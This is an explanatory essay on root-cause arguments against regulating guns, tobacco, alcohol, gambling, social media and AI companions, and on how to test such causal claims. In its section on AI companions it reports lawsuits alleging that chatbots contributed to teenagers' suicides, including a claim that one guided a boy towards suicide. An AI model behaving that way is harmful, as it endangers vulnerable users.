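# Root-cause arguments against regulating harmful technologies: how to tell a valid causal claim from deflection

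## What a root-cause argument is

A root-cause argument is the claim that regulating or blaming a product is a mistake because the harm comes from a deeper cause. The deeper cause is a social or personal condition, such as poverty, loneliness or mental illness, that exists before a person comes into contact with the product. Politicians, companies and commentators have used the argument about cigarettes, guns, gambling, social media and, most recently, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners.

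The debate after a school shooting in Minneapolis shows what a root-cause argument looks like. On August 27, 2025, a shooter fired through the windows of Annunciation Catholic Church during a school Mass, killing two children and injuring 21 other people. A week later, a mother whose son had been inside the church begged Vice President JD Vance to act and named a ban on "these weapons" as one step, according to CBS News' *Vice President JD Vance visits Annunciation to pay respects to victims* (2025). Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, wanted the legislature to vote on such a ban. Tom Emmer, a Minnesota congressman and the House majority whip, said instead that "The way forward is to address the mental health crisis", along with helping police crack down on crime. The state Senate passed an assault weapons ban 34 to 33 in May 2026, as FOX 9 reported in *Minnesota Senate approves gun violence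 bill that includes ban on assault weapons* (2026), but the session ended without a vote in the state House, according to CBS News' *Minnesota legislative session ends with no House vote on gun reform bill*.

The reply comes in stronger and weaker versions. After a church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, President Trump said "This isn't a guns situation" and called it a mental health problem "at the highest level" (Fortune, 2017). That version leaves the gun out of the explanation. Minnesota state representative Danny Nadeau's statement on the Annunciation shooting is more careful. Nadeau (2025) called firearm access "an easy target" and put mental health care and early intervention first, but also accepted a finding that keeping guns from high-risk people reduces violence. Restricting a product cannot help if the product plays no part in the harm, but it might still be worth doing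 if the product only matters less than something else.

### The disputes

Cigarette manufacturers made an early version of this argument. Smoking causes lung cancer and heart disease, but for decades they pointed to other possible causes, such as heredity and air pollution. Their own internal documents later exposed this strategy.

In the American dispute over guns, the harms are mass shootings, other homicides and suicides, and politicians most often name mental illness as the deeper cause. After an 18-year-old killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, Governor Greg Abbott spoke mainly about mental illness but also said the gunman had no history of it (KERA News, *In Uvalde, Abbott focuses on mental health*, 2022). Abbott's election opponent, Beto O'Rourke, said it was "insane" to let an 18-year-old buy an AR-15 rifle. The dispute continues. In October 2026, a 16-year-old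 killed three young children and a teacher at an elementary school in Bend, Oregon (Brangham, *Oregon school shooter attacked special education classroom, police say*, 2026).

Critics blame gambling products, such as slot machines, casino games and round-the-clock betting apps, for debt, addiction and suicide. The root-cause argument is that these harms come from the gambler's addictive disposition, earlier depression or existing money trouble.

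Critics of social media allege that it causes depression, anxiety, self-harm and compulsive use among teenagers. Skeptics instead blame family breakdown, pressure at school, or mental illness that began before the teenager had a phone. Google, Meta and TikTok sued in late 2026 to block a California law meant to protect minors from social media addiction, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026).

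An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker designs for friendship, romance or emotional support, or that people commonly use that way, which can include a general assistant. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* similarly covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of keeping up a relationship over repeated conversations. California's definition is slightly broader than New York's because the New York law also refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history or start conversations unprompted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. More than 20 million people were using one such service, Character.AI, when Turkle and Pataranutaporn wrote *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*.

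That boy was Sewell Setzer III, who died in February 2024 after falling in love with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company. CBS News reported in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (2026) that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine say a chatbot guided their son towards suicide, and that they want legal guardrails. *Fake Love and the Real Crisis of Gen-Z*, an essay in the student publication The Stanford Review, presents loneliness as the deeper cause. It argues that blaming Setzer's death on AI "attacks the symptom, rather than the cause", and recommends churches, book clubs, cheaper housing and support for families instead.

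### Nearer causes and deeper ones

A simple test of whether something caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a car with worn tyres skids off a wet bend. It would have held the road if the road had been dry or the tyres had been good. The tyres and the rain are therefore both causes, and it makes little sense to ask which of them "really" did it. Each is a contributory cause, meaning a factor without which some of the harm would not have happened, even though other factors were also needed. According to *Beyond the 'transition' frameworks*, scientists came to think this way about disease during the twentieth century, as they gave up looking for a single agent or event behind each outcome. The phrase "the root cause" fits this view poorly because it suggests a single cause.

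The word "some" in the definition also matters because laws apply to many cases at once. Nadeau's claim that no amount of gun control would have stopped the Annunciation shooter is about one person. Connecticut tightened its gun laws after the 2012 massacre at an elementary school in Newtown. Governor Dan Malloy said he did not expect the measures to stop every mass shooting, but that they "will surely save many lives" (The Texas Tribune, *This time, Gov. Greg Abbott has few suggestions*, 2022). Nadeau and Malloy could both be right, because a restriction that would not have prevented the case that prompted it can still prevent others.

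Causes can also form a chain. Public health researchers call a cause proximal if it acts directly on health and distal if it acts through other causes, as *The health impacts of globalisation* explains. *Evidence for Health III* gives an example from Jeff Reading, a former director of a Canadian institute for Aboriginal health. Many people would say that diet and exercise cause diabetes, but poor diet and lack of exercise result from poverty and lack of choice, which have further causes of their own. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot calls these deeper causes "the causes of the causes". Products are usually proximal causes. *Health system outcomes and determinants amenable to public health in industrialized countries*, for example, counts alcohol and tobacco use among the proximal determinants.

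A nearer cause is still real when a deeper one lies behind it. Suppose a cold night puts ice on the front step and the postman slips on it. Salting the step would prevent the fall without changing the weather, so it is worth doing even though winter is the root cause. If a deeper cause always displaced the nearer one, poverty in Reading's example would be displaced by whatever caused it, and so on without end. Calling a cause deeper places it further back in the chain, but doesn't establish how much harm a government would prevent by acting there or how long that would take.

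A deeper cause does not always explain why a product is available or used. Mental illness, for example, does not make guns available, but illness and access to a gun can both contribute to a shooting. Loneliness could lead a teenager to an AI companion that then does harm, in which case both are part of the same causal chain. Or loneliness could cause both the chatbot use and the despair, while the chatbot contributes nothing. The deeper cause is a reason not to blame the product only in this last case, and a survey taken at one point in time will often produce similar results in all three.

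Two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI and collected 413,509 of their messages, according to *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*. Users who chatted more often, disclosed more about themselves and had fewer human relationships reported lower well-being. The chatting may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may chat more. The title of a 2026 Stanford news summary about Character.AI users, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, leans towards the first explanation, but the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

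A natural experiment can provide better evidence. It is a change in law or access that affects some people or places and not others, so that researchers can compare the two. Suppose one county bans the sale of fireworks and a neighboring county does not. Families in both counties have similar incomes, tempers and drinking habits, and none of these change when the ban begins. If burn injuries then fall only in the first county, the ban is the likely reason, unless something else differed, such as rain on the Fourth of July. Natural experiments suit disputes about root causes because the law or access changes while the deeper cause stays roughly the same.

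Some residents of the first county will drive over the line to buy fireworks, or make their own. This is substitution, in which people switch to another product or means when a rule restricts the first, cancelling some or all of the rule's benefit. It is among the more serious points a root-cause argument can include, and it can be tested with evidence. The Stanford Review essay relies on substitution when it argues that, without AI chatbots, lonely teenagers "would find solace elsewhere", for instance on Omegle, a site that paired anonymous strangers and that the essay considers more dangerous. The essay doesn't measure how many would switch, and Omegle is a poor example because it had closed in November 2023, some months before Setzer died.

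### Why the argument deserves a hearing

Looking for deeper causes is a respectable habit, and public health has its own parable about it. In a 1975 essay the sociologist John McKinlay retold a colleague's story of a doctor who keeps pulling drowning people out of a river and never has time to see who is upstream pushing them in. McKinlay wanted more attention to the "root causes" of illness and less to treating one patient after another, according to *Medical-Legal Partnerships Reinvigorate Systems Lawyering Using an Upstream Approach*. There is substance behind the parable. Education, employment, income and housing all influence who falls ill. *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* notes that researchers often rank upstream measures among the most promising for health inequalities, and that measures which lean on individual effort can widen the gaps, because better-off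 people have more money, time and energy to respond. (It also cautions that most interventions do not fall neatly into upstream or downstream.)

Social conditions shape crime as well, and people who study violence use the language of root causes in good faith. In MPR News' *Annunciation victim's family asks for study of mass shooters* (2025), the gun violence researcher Jillian Peterson said after the Annunciation shooting that nobody can solve such problems without understanding "what their root causes are". She also complained that cuts had taken away hundreds of millions of dollars in grants for such work. Some product scares have also been mistaken, such as the fear that comic books were turning children into delinquents, which American senators held hearings on in 1954. Anyone who dismissed every root-cause argument as an industry trick would have been wrong about comic books.

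A root-cause argument can also count against the product. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* starts from a crisis of loneliness and depression and concludes that money colleagues want to spend on AI therapy should go to training professionals and building communities instead. The deeper cause may itself be a company. In McKinlay's version of the river story, somebody was pushing people in, and McKinlay meant large corporations. Van Schalkwyk, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, object that later retellings have people "falling" in, which leaves out the companies. They cite an estimate that tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels account for at least a third of preventable deaths worldwide each year, not counting guns and gambling. Even the Stanford Review essay, which defends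 AI companions against scapegoating, blames the loneliness of the young on "tech platforms" that displaced parents, teachers and friends. If that is right, young people's loneliness is a poor reason to leave technology products alone.

### Two questions to keep apart

Every root-cause argument raises the questions of whether its causal claim is true and whether that claim counts against the proposed rule. People tend to answer one question and assume they have answered both.

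Some causal claims are hard to test. "Anybody who shoots somebody else has a mental health challenge. Period," Abbott said after Uvalde, as quoted in Good Morning America's *As Gov. Abbott places shooting blame on mental health*. If the shooting proves the illness, no shooter could be a counterexample, and the claim can't help us predict who will shoot or compare one place with another. Abbott also argued that Chicago, Los Angeles and New York disprove the idea that tougher gun laws solve the problem. That is a separate claim about whether such laws work, and if true, it would weigh against new gun laws even if mental illness had nothing to do with shootings.

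A causal claim may be true without weakening the case for a rule. The Gibbons Institute's *AI Companions* accepts that AI did not create the loneliness epidemic, but still calls for laws that limit vulnerable groups' access to the technology and hold companies accountable for exploitative practices. The Minnesota Senate's package combined an assault weapons ban and millions of dollars for mental health support in one bill. North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, asked for both behavioral health resources and tougher gun measures in November 2026, according to WWAY's *Gov. Stein pushes more mental health resources, gun safety measures* (2026). A product restriction (a rule that limits access to a product or changes its design, price or marketing) and a deeper remedy (a policy that targets the deeper cause) compete only if there isn't enough money, time or political attention for both. That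 is sometimes the case, but anyone who claims it should have to provide evidence.

Deflection is the use of a causal claim, true or false, to turn attention away from a remedy that the claim gives no reason to reject. The speaker's record is not a reliable way to detect it. NBC San Diego's *Abbott Calls Texas School Shooting a Mental Health Issue* reports that Abbott had cut $211 million from the department that oversees mental health programs in Texas the month before the Uvalde shooting. The cut is fair evidence about Abbott's priorities, but not about what causes shootings, because the extent to which mental illness is a cause would be the same if the budget had doubled.

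Several checks help answer the two questions. A reader can split the argument into claims that evidence could refute, compare countries and laws where the deeper cause is about equally common, and look at what happened when a product changed but its users did not. It also helps to ask whether people switch to substitutes when a product is restricted, whether a deeper remedy has done more good than a restriction, and whether the product causes the harm at all. The last step is to decide who is responsible when a harm has many causes, which data alone can't settle because it is partly a moral question.

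## How the argument has been used, from cigarettes to social media

Root-cause arguments about very different products often sound alike, so older examples make new ones easier to recognize. The cigarette industry left the fullest record. A legal settlement in the late 1990s put millions of its internal documents online, and the public health researcher Mark Petticrew and colleagues in London spent about a decade searching them, according to KPBS (2014).

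### Cigarettes and stress

Hans Selye, a hormone researcher in Canada, pioneered the scientific study of stress. His 1936 letter to the journal *Nature* described how rats' bodies reacted to strain, with enlarged adrenal glands and stomach ulcers. *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"* (Petticrew and Lee, 2011) found that the tobacco industry later funded Selye extensively and used his research in litigation to argue that smoking does not cause coronary heart disease or cancer.

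Selye approached the tobacco industry first, asking the American Tobacco Company for money in 1958, but it refused, according to VICE's *The 'Father of Stress' Was a Tobacco Industry Shill* (2017). A year later, a lawyer who defended tobacco companies against liability suits recruited him to help argue that a correlation between smoking and cancer does not prove causation. In 1966, Selye wrote a report for lawyers representing several companies, including Philip Morris and Lorillard, for $2,000. The lawyers agreed among themselves that the report should say smoking was unlikely to have any biological means of damaging the heart and arteries. At the height of the relationship, the industry-backed Council for Tobacco Research paid Selye $50,000 a year under a three-year agreement that ended in 1975. He also testified against anti-smoking legislation before a committee of the Canadian House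 of Commons.

Stress was useful to the lawyers because it might be a confounder, a common cause of both smoking and illness, just as loneliness might cause both chatbot use and despair. If anxious people smoke more and anxiety also damages the heart, smokers will have more heart attacks than non-smokers even if cigarettes are harmless. This hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers can test it by comparing smokers and non-smokers under similar stress, but a defense lawyer may only need a jury to find it plausible.

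The documents are good evidence of who paid for the research and what the lawyers wanted from it. They don't show that stress is harmless, and Selye had worked out the basic biology of the stress response before any tobacco money arrived. Petticrew told VICE that nobody can read that literature today without considering how far the money tainted it. The funding is a fair reason to distrust the stress research, but the case against cigarettes had to come from studies of smokers.

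By the 1970s researchers were losing interest in Selye's theory and turning to the "Type A" personality, hurried and easily angered, as a cause of heart disease. Tobacco companies then funded their work. Petticrew told KPBS that Type A is "to a large extent a construct of the tobacco industry", which slightly overstates the industry's role, because two cardiologists had described it in the 1950s.

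Public health researchers use the term "alternative-causation argument" for a message that stresses other causes of a harm to cast doubt on a product's part in it. British American Tobacco was still using one in 1992, when a company text called cancer "a very complex disease" and listed work, diet, viruses, heredity and stress alongside smoking (reprinted in Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, *Manufacturing doubt*, 2022). Courts went on hearing similar arguments. Stanford Medicine's *Physicians testified for tobacco companies against plaintiffs* (2015) describes a review of depositions and trial testimony by Robert Jackler, an ear, nose and throat specialist at Stanford. Jackler found that six doctors in his own field, appearing for tobacco companies, had suggested other causes for plaintiffs' cancers, such as salted fish and mouthwash, and that the scientific literature repeatedly contradicted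 them.

### Alcohol, food and gambling

Petticrew and colleagues (2017), in *'Nothing can be done until everything is done'*, asked whether the alcohol, food, sugary drinks and gambling industries also argue this way. They searched industry websites, the trade press and reports of parliamentary health committees for statements in which companies and trade bodies appealed to complexity, then sorted them by theme. Companies repeatedly claimed that the causes of a problem are too complex for anyone to blame a single product, and that regulation is too simple a response to a complex problem.

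The World Spirits Alliance, a trade body, wrote to a World Health Organization hearing in 2009: "The reasons for alcohol misuse are complex, yet solutions are often simplistic". International producers of spirits, wine and beer called the problem complex in 20 of 37 submissions and objected to applying the same solution everywhere in 25.

Food and soft drink companies drew the same contrast. The British Soft Drinks Association said taxing soft drinks would not curb obesity, because the causes of obesity are "far more complex than this simplistic approach implies". When two New York teenagers sued McDonald's over their obesity in 2002, the company successfully argued that obesity has many causes and that the plaintiffs had to rule out the others. Coca-Cola was more concrete in a statement that Maani and colleagues reprint, which said that young people in Finland drink few soft drinks but are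 often overweight, while the opposite is true in the Netherlands. Readers can check that claim, but the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much.

In Britain the gambling dispute centered on fixed-odds betting terminals, touch-screen machines in betting shops that offer fast games such as roulette. The bookmaker Gala Coral said in 2014 that "Problem gambling is complex and is about the person not the specific product". In 2017 the Association of British Bookmakers welcomed research by the regulator, the Gambling Commission, as more evidence that "focusing on stake or a single class of venue is the wrong approach".

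Gala Coral left the machine out of its explanation, much as President Trump left out the gun after the Sutherland Springs shooting. The bookmakers' association made a weaker inference, that limiting stakes is a mistake because problem gambling is complex. This doesn't follow, because a harm with ten causes may still fall a long way when a government changes one of them. The association also read the research as showing no relationship between the machines and problem gambling, which, if true, would be a much better argument against a stake limit than complexity.

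Petticrew and colleagues also found that companies that rejected regulation as too simple tended to recommend equally simple measures, mainly information, education and personal responsibility. The Association of British Bookmakers favored "effective education and prevention techniques". The chief executive of McDonald's called obesity complex and then suggested better communication about balanced diets. The Portman Group, which the British alcohol industry set up to promote social responsibility, told a European Union consultation that health warning labels don't work, but in the same document it praised labels with simple messages such as "Please enjoy responsibly". A company could reply that education is cheap and doesn't interfere with the many people who drink or gamble safely. That may be a reasonable argument, but it doesn't depend on the problem being complex.

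The study is limited because Petticrew and colleagues went looking for appeals to complexity, and most of their examples are illustrations they chose. The count of 20 out of 37 is more informative because it has a denominator, but they did not count how many health charities or government departments call alcohol misuse complex. Public health researchers use the word constantly, and Petticrew and colleagues accept that these problems really are complex. If health bodies use it as often as brewers do, we could infer little from it about who was speaking or why.

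Bhuptani, Boniface and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate Political Activity of the Alcohol and Gambling Industries*, dealt with part of this problem by analysing every industry response to two House of Lords inquiries. These made up 19 of the 161 responses to an inquiry into alcohol licensing and 28 of the 98 responses to one on gambling. Both industries said that only a minority of customers come to harm and stressed individual responsibility. Pubs and bars also blamed shops, and betting shops blamed online operators. But Bhuptani and colleagues compared the two industries with each other rather than with the other respondents, and they say their method can't show how much any of this influenced policy.

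*Pregnancy, Fertility, Breastfeeding, and Alcohol Consumption* (Lim, Van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2019) compared the websites of 23 organizations funded by the alcohol industry with 19 government health sites. Four of the industry-funded sites suggested alternative causes for harms from drinking in pregnancy, and none of the government sites did, though with so few websites the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Omitting a harm was a much more common tactic than suggesting another cause for it, and readers who look only for root-cause arguments will miss these omissions. Only 10 of the 23 industry-funded sites gave any information on fetal alcohol syndrome, the best-known of these harms, compared with 17 of the 19 government sites.

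The alcohol case is unusually clear. The International Alliance for Responsible Drinking, an industry body, listed poverty, domestic violence and drinking alone among the risk factors for fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, the range of harms that alcohol does to a child before birth. Poverty may well affect which drinkers' children develop the disorder or how badly, but it cannot cause the disorder without alcohol.

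Almost all of this research comes from overlapping teams. Petticrew is an author of the Selye study, the 2017 study, the pregnancy study and *Manufacturing doubt*, and researchers at his London school worked on the House of Lords study. The researchers quote their material at length, so readers can judge it, but because the teams overlap, the studies don't independently confirm one another.

### Guns

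On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. In the National Rifle Association's response a week later, its leader, Wayne LaPierre, blamed violent video games and films, the news media, gun-free school zones and the lack of a national database of mentally ill people. He asked Congress to pay for armed police officers in every school. Several of those are claims about deeper causes, but his main remedy, armed guards, would act at the last moment, just as a limit on magazine size would, and would do nothing about anyone's mental health or interest in violent games.

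On the whole, the press did not adopt this account. *Media Agenda Setting Regarding Gun Violence before and after a Mass Shooting* (Jashinsky, Magnusson and colleagues, 2017) coded national news pieces on gun violence. The share that held individuals responsible fell from 63 percent before Sandy Hook to 32 percent after, while the share that held lawmakers responsible rose from 30 to 66 percent. Proposals to make guns less lethal appeared in 9 percent of pieces before the shooting and 57 percent afterward. These figures describe coverage as a whole and can't show what it would have been like if the NRA had said nothing.

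In August 2019, two days after a gunman killed more than 20 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, President Trump said that "Mental illness and hatred pulls the trigger, not the gun". The sentence became famous as a refusal to consider gun laws, but in the same speech Trump called for "red flag" laws, which let a court take guns away from someone it judges dangerous. Those laws are narrow product restrictions. Speakers often support more regulation than their most quoted line implies, so it's worth reading the whole speech.

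In 2025, the day after the Annunciation shooting in Minneapolis, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Fox News that the National Institutes of Health was starting studies of whether antidepressants and other psychiatric drugs contribute to violence. This is an unusual root-cause argument because the suggested cause is another product. It is also hard to reconcile with the more familiar argument that untreated mental illness leads to shootings, which implies that more treatment should help. For many patients treatment means medication, so more of it could make things worse if the drugs contribute to violence. A politician who wants to use both arguments against gun laws needs to explain how they fit together. Kennedy's question can at least be tested with data, since tens of millions of people take these drugs in countries with very different rates of gun violence.

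### Guns or antisemitism after Bondi Beach

On December 14, 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people. Within hours, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would reform its gun laws. Jewish community leaders replied that antisemitism and Islamist immigration, not firearms regulations, had driven the attack, according to JNS's *Australian Jews call gun laws a deflection after Sydney massacre* (2025).

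Several politicians made the argument in its strong form. David Littleproud, leader of the rural-based National Party, said existing gun laws were not responsible and the real failure was the country's response to antisemitism, according to Ta Nea's *Bondi attack sparks fierce debate over guns, antisemitism and security failures* (2025). The federal MP Tony Pasin called the attack "the inevitable consequence" of that failure in a statement titled *A twisted ideology is the danger not guns*. Josh Frydenberg, a former cabinet minister, said guns may have taken the lives but "it was radical Islamist ideology that pulled the trigger", according to The Spectator Australia's *A gun crackdown is easier than confronting Australia's Islamist menace* (2025). Trump had used the same figure of speech six years earlier.

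"Inevitable" is a strong claim, because hatred of Jews may explain why the two men wanted to kill people at a Hanukkah party without explaining how they were able to kill 15. The Jerusalem Post's *Gun buyback to begin after Bondi Beach massacre conducted with legal guns* reports that they had obtained their guns legally, so the rules on who can own which guns were relevant to what happened. Stricter rules might have changed nothing if the men had found illegal guns or used another weapon, but that is an argument about substitution and needs its own evidence.

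John Howard was the most quoted critic. As prime minister, he had brought in Australia's strict gun laws after the Port Arthur massacre of 1996, and opponents of new laws were glad to have him on their side. But Elmas (2025) found in *Disinformation pages shift focus to John Howard in Bondi attack aftermath* that social media pages had made up quotes in which Howard accused Albanese of betraying Australia. Howard did say that talk of guns should not become "a pretext to avoid the broader debate" about antisemitism, as Johnson reported in *Bondi Beach shooting*, but according to The Jewish Chronicle he also supported new gun measures "where sensible tightening can occur".

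Howard's complaint was therefore that the government might use a product restriction to avoid a deeper remedy, not that antisemitism made gun reform pointless. This reverses the usual accusation of deflection. It can happen, because a government can pass and announce a gun law, while reducing hatred takes longer and is harder to measure. The columnist Ebony Bennett, in *The stark reality we need face about guns in Australia* (2025), carried by QOSHE, answered that "Precisely no one" was offering gun reform as the only solution, and called talk of a distraction cynical.

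The government's next steps are the best evidence on that point. The Jerusalem Post reported that by August 2026 it had enacted a gun buyback, tighter license checks and a crackdown on hate. The gun laws therefore did not prevent legislation against antisemitism, although that legislation may not reduce antisemitism itself. *Labor's distraction* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia that August, still called the buyback "a classic exercise in misdirection". That criticism is about the government's motives, not about whether the buyback will save lives.

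### Social media before the trials

Social media companies were making similar statements well before the first trials over harm to young users in 2026. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that mental health is a complex issue and that existing research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. As the first trial approached, Meta wrote on its website that blaming teenagers' troubles on one factor ignores other pressures on them, such as schoolwork, school safety, economic hardship and substance abuse. (Its lawyers went on to argue in court that one young plaintiff's troubles came from her home life.)

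Zuckerberg's testimony and the website statement contain different claims, although companies tend to use them together. Zuckerberg said that nobody had proved that the product does harm, while the claim in the website statement is that other things do. Instagram could still be harmful even if teenagers face many other pressures, and a lack of proof against it wouldn't show that schoolwork is to blame.

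Trade groups have relied less on causal arguments. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, has challenged state laws mainly on free speech grounds and argues that parents, rather than legislators, should decide what children do online. Evidence that social media harms teenagers doesn't by itself refute that argument. Meta has supported laws that would make app stores check users' ages and ask parents for permission. Apple and Google run the main app stores, so Meta's position resembles the betting shops' habit of pointing at online operators, though app stores might also be a sensible place to check ages.

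This resembles what drinks producers argued in 2009 and British American Tobacco argued in 1992, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the claim is false. By 1992 scientists had known for decades that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 researchers without industry ties still disagreed about how social media affects mental health.

### What the argument does to listeners

None of this shows whether anyone is persuaded, which Maani and colleagues tested directly in *Manufacturing doubt*. They ran five randomized trials with members of an online survey panel, covering smoking and lung cancer, alcohol and breast cancer, alcohol in pregnancy, sugary drinks and obesity, and fossil fuels. In each trial, they randomly assigned participants to read a short message from either an industry-sponsored source or an independent one, such as a health service or campaign group. The messages did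 not name their sources. Participants then said whether they were certain that the product increases the risk, certain that it does not, or uncertain. Across the trials, 3,284 people read an industry-sponsored message and 3,297 read an independent one.

The outcome was any answer other than certainty that the product increases the risk. Industry-sponsored messages raised the odds of such an answer by 60 percent compared with independent messages (odds ratio 1.60, 95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). If 20 in 100 readers of the independent message were unsure or wrong, about 29 in 100 readers of the industry message would be. The effect was largest among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject (odds ratio 2.24), smaller among those who rated themselves moderately knowledgeable (1.85), and smallest among those who considered themselves very or extremely knowledgeable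 (1.28). From the same starting point of 20 in 100, those ratios would give about 36, 32 and 24 in 100.

Christopher Snowdon, a persistent critic of public health campaigners, attacked the study in "Behold the merchants of doubt!" (2022), a post on the blog *Velvet Glove, Iron Fist*. Snowdon's main objection is that the industry messages were mostly true. One, from Drinkaware, a British charity that the alcohol industry funds, listed alcohol as a risk factor for breast cancer alongside age, family history and height. Some of the "independent" messages came from pressure groups, including one that read, in full, "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." The classification is correct, but it reflects how strong the evidence is that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, and Snowdon reasonably thinks most readers would misunderstand it. Snowdon estimates that the industry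 messages moved about seven percent of participants from certainty to uncertainty.

Snowdon is right about many of the texts, but this weakens the study less than he suggests. A list of true facts can leave people with a less accurate belief, and an experiment can test whether it does. For example, the British American Tobacco message's list of other factors is hard to fault, but a reader who comes away unsure whether smoking causes lung cancer has still been misled. Snowdon's objection is stronger for sugary drinks, where he cites reviews that found no effect on weight. If that evidence is mixed, the study counted some reasonable doubt as error.

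A more basic limit is that nobody read a neutral message or no message at all, so the trials can't show whether the industry texts created doubt or the independent texts removed it. The paired texts also differed in more than their mention of other causes. The British health service's message on smoking said that heavy smokers are 25 times more likely to get lung cancer, and such a striking number might account for much of the gap. A cleaner test would give everyone the same facts about the product and give half of them the list of other causes as well. Maani and colleagues also measured beliefs about risk straight after people read the messages, so the trials don't show whether the doubt lasts or whether it makes people less willing to support a tax or a ban.

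*Effects of News Media Messages About Mass Shootings* (McGinty, Webster and Barry, 2013) did measure support for gun laws, in an experiment run in May and June 2012, before the Sandy Hook shooting. The researchers randomly assigned 1,797 American adults to read one of three short news stories or none. All three stories described the same mass shooting by a person with a history of serious mental illness. One contained only that description, another added a proposal to keep guns from people with serious mental illness, and the third added a proposal to ban large-capacity magazines, which hold more than ten rounds.

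People who read about the shooting were less willing to work with someone who had a serious mental illness or to have such a person as a neighbor. McGinty told The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2013) that their attitudes toward the mentally ill were 10 to 20 percent more negative than those of the group that read nothing, but acknowledged that the setting was artificial. Even in the group that read nothing, 40 percent thought people with serious mental illness were likely to be far more dangerous than the general population.

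A story about a mentally ill shooter raised support both for keeping guns from the seriously mentally ill and for banning large-capacity magazines. If blaming mental illness distracted people from guns, support for gun restrictions should have fallen. Adding a proposed magazine ban to the story raised support for the ban further, but adding a proposal to keep guns from the seriously mentally ill had no such effect on support for that policy. McGinty, Webster and Barry suggest that the focus on illness may lead readers to see shootings as isolated acts that gun laws can't prevent. They also mention a simpler explanation, that support for keeping guns from this group was already 71 percent among people who had read nothing and had little room to rise.

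Either way, the experiment didn't test the root-cause argument, because nobody in the stories claimed that illness rather than guns was to blame. All three stories also said that the shooter was mentally ill, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning illness from the effect of describing a massacre.

The paper's supplement also suggests that the effects were fragile. Among the half or so of participants who answered the mental illness questions first, the plain shooting story roughly doubled the odds of a negative answer on each of the three questions. Among those who answered the gun questions first, its effect on the mental illness answers was smaller and not clearly different from zero. The gun answers show much the same pattern. The plain story multiplied the odds of supporting a magazine ban by about 2.5 when the gun questions came first and had no detectable effect when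 they came second. The story's effect may have worn off within minutes, or answering one set of questions may have changed how people thought about the next.

News coverage of a real attack lasts for weeks and may affect attitudes more than a paragraph in an online survey. *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide* describes a 1996 study that used national surveys from the former West Germany. After two people with schizophrenia attacked politicians, and the press covered both attacks heavily, the public wanted more distance from people with the illness. This study is closer to ordinary life than the online survey, but without random assignment, other events could have contributed to the change. Neither study measured the effect of a politician saying after a shooting that the problem is mental illness, not guns. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same news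 story and including the politician's statement in only one version.

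## Splitting the argument into claims that can be tested

A root-cause argument often packs several claims into a few sentences. Suppose a town council wants to stop the shop beside a park from selling strong cider after 9 p.m. because of fights in the park. The shopkeeper objects: "Cider isn't the problem. People drink here because there's no work. Make me stop at nine and they'll walk to the gas station. Spend the money on jobs, and let grown men answer for what they do." Some of these claims may be true and others false, and not all of them are relevant to the rule. Most root-cause arguments consist of one or more of five claims.

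1. The product causes no harm. If there would be just as many fights without the cider, the rule has no benefit to set against its cost, and the shopkeeper wins. The best evidence comes from places with the same deeper cause and different access to the product, such as equally poor towns with and without late sales.

2. The product causes less harm than the deeper cause does. Testing this means estimating how many fights would stop if everyone had work, and how many would stop if nobody sold cider at night. The claim is often true, but it is no reason to reject the rule. If the rule would prevent 20 fights a year, it prevents 20 whether unemployment causes 40 or 400.

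3. The restriction will fail because people will substitute. The evidence to look for is the total number of fights after a similar rule elsewhere, including fights among people who bought their drink at the gas station. Cider sales alone would mislead, because they would fall even if everyone switched to vodka. Complete substitution defeats a rule and partial substitution shrinks its benefit. If people switch to something more dangerous, the rule may do more harm than good.

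4. The deeper remedy would do more good. Nobody can test this until someone names the remedy and says what it would cost and how long it would take. Even if it is true, it counts against the rule only when the town can't do both, and closing a till at nine costs the council very little.

5. Someone else is responsible. The man who throws a punch is to blame for it, but a town can still put a railing on a dangerous path when the people who fall off it were careless. Responsibility matters more to fairness. Peaceful customers may ask why they should lose their evening cider because of other people's fights, and no study can answer them.

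The shopkeeper may also have good objections unrelated to root causes, such as lost trade or the customers' freedom. These deserve a separate answer from the council, because dealing with the causal claims does not address them.

### Roots and levers

Some American activists and scholars also use a root-cause argument to call for abolishing the police. They argue that crime comes from poverty and inequality, which officers can't cure. Policing resembles a product restriction because both act close to the harm and leave the deeper cause in place. In *Root causes and police abolition*, the philosopher Jake Monaghan (2026) set out two versions of the abolitionists' argument.

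The simple root-cause argument for abolishing the police is that poverty and inequality are the root causes of crime and policing doesn't address them. Monaghan points out that this argument also needs the premise that we should address problems only at their roots, and that this premise is false. Poverty may raise people's blood pressure through stress and bad food, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop treating high blood pressure. Similarly, activists who blame capitalism for homelessness don't ask cities to close homeless shelters.

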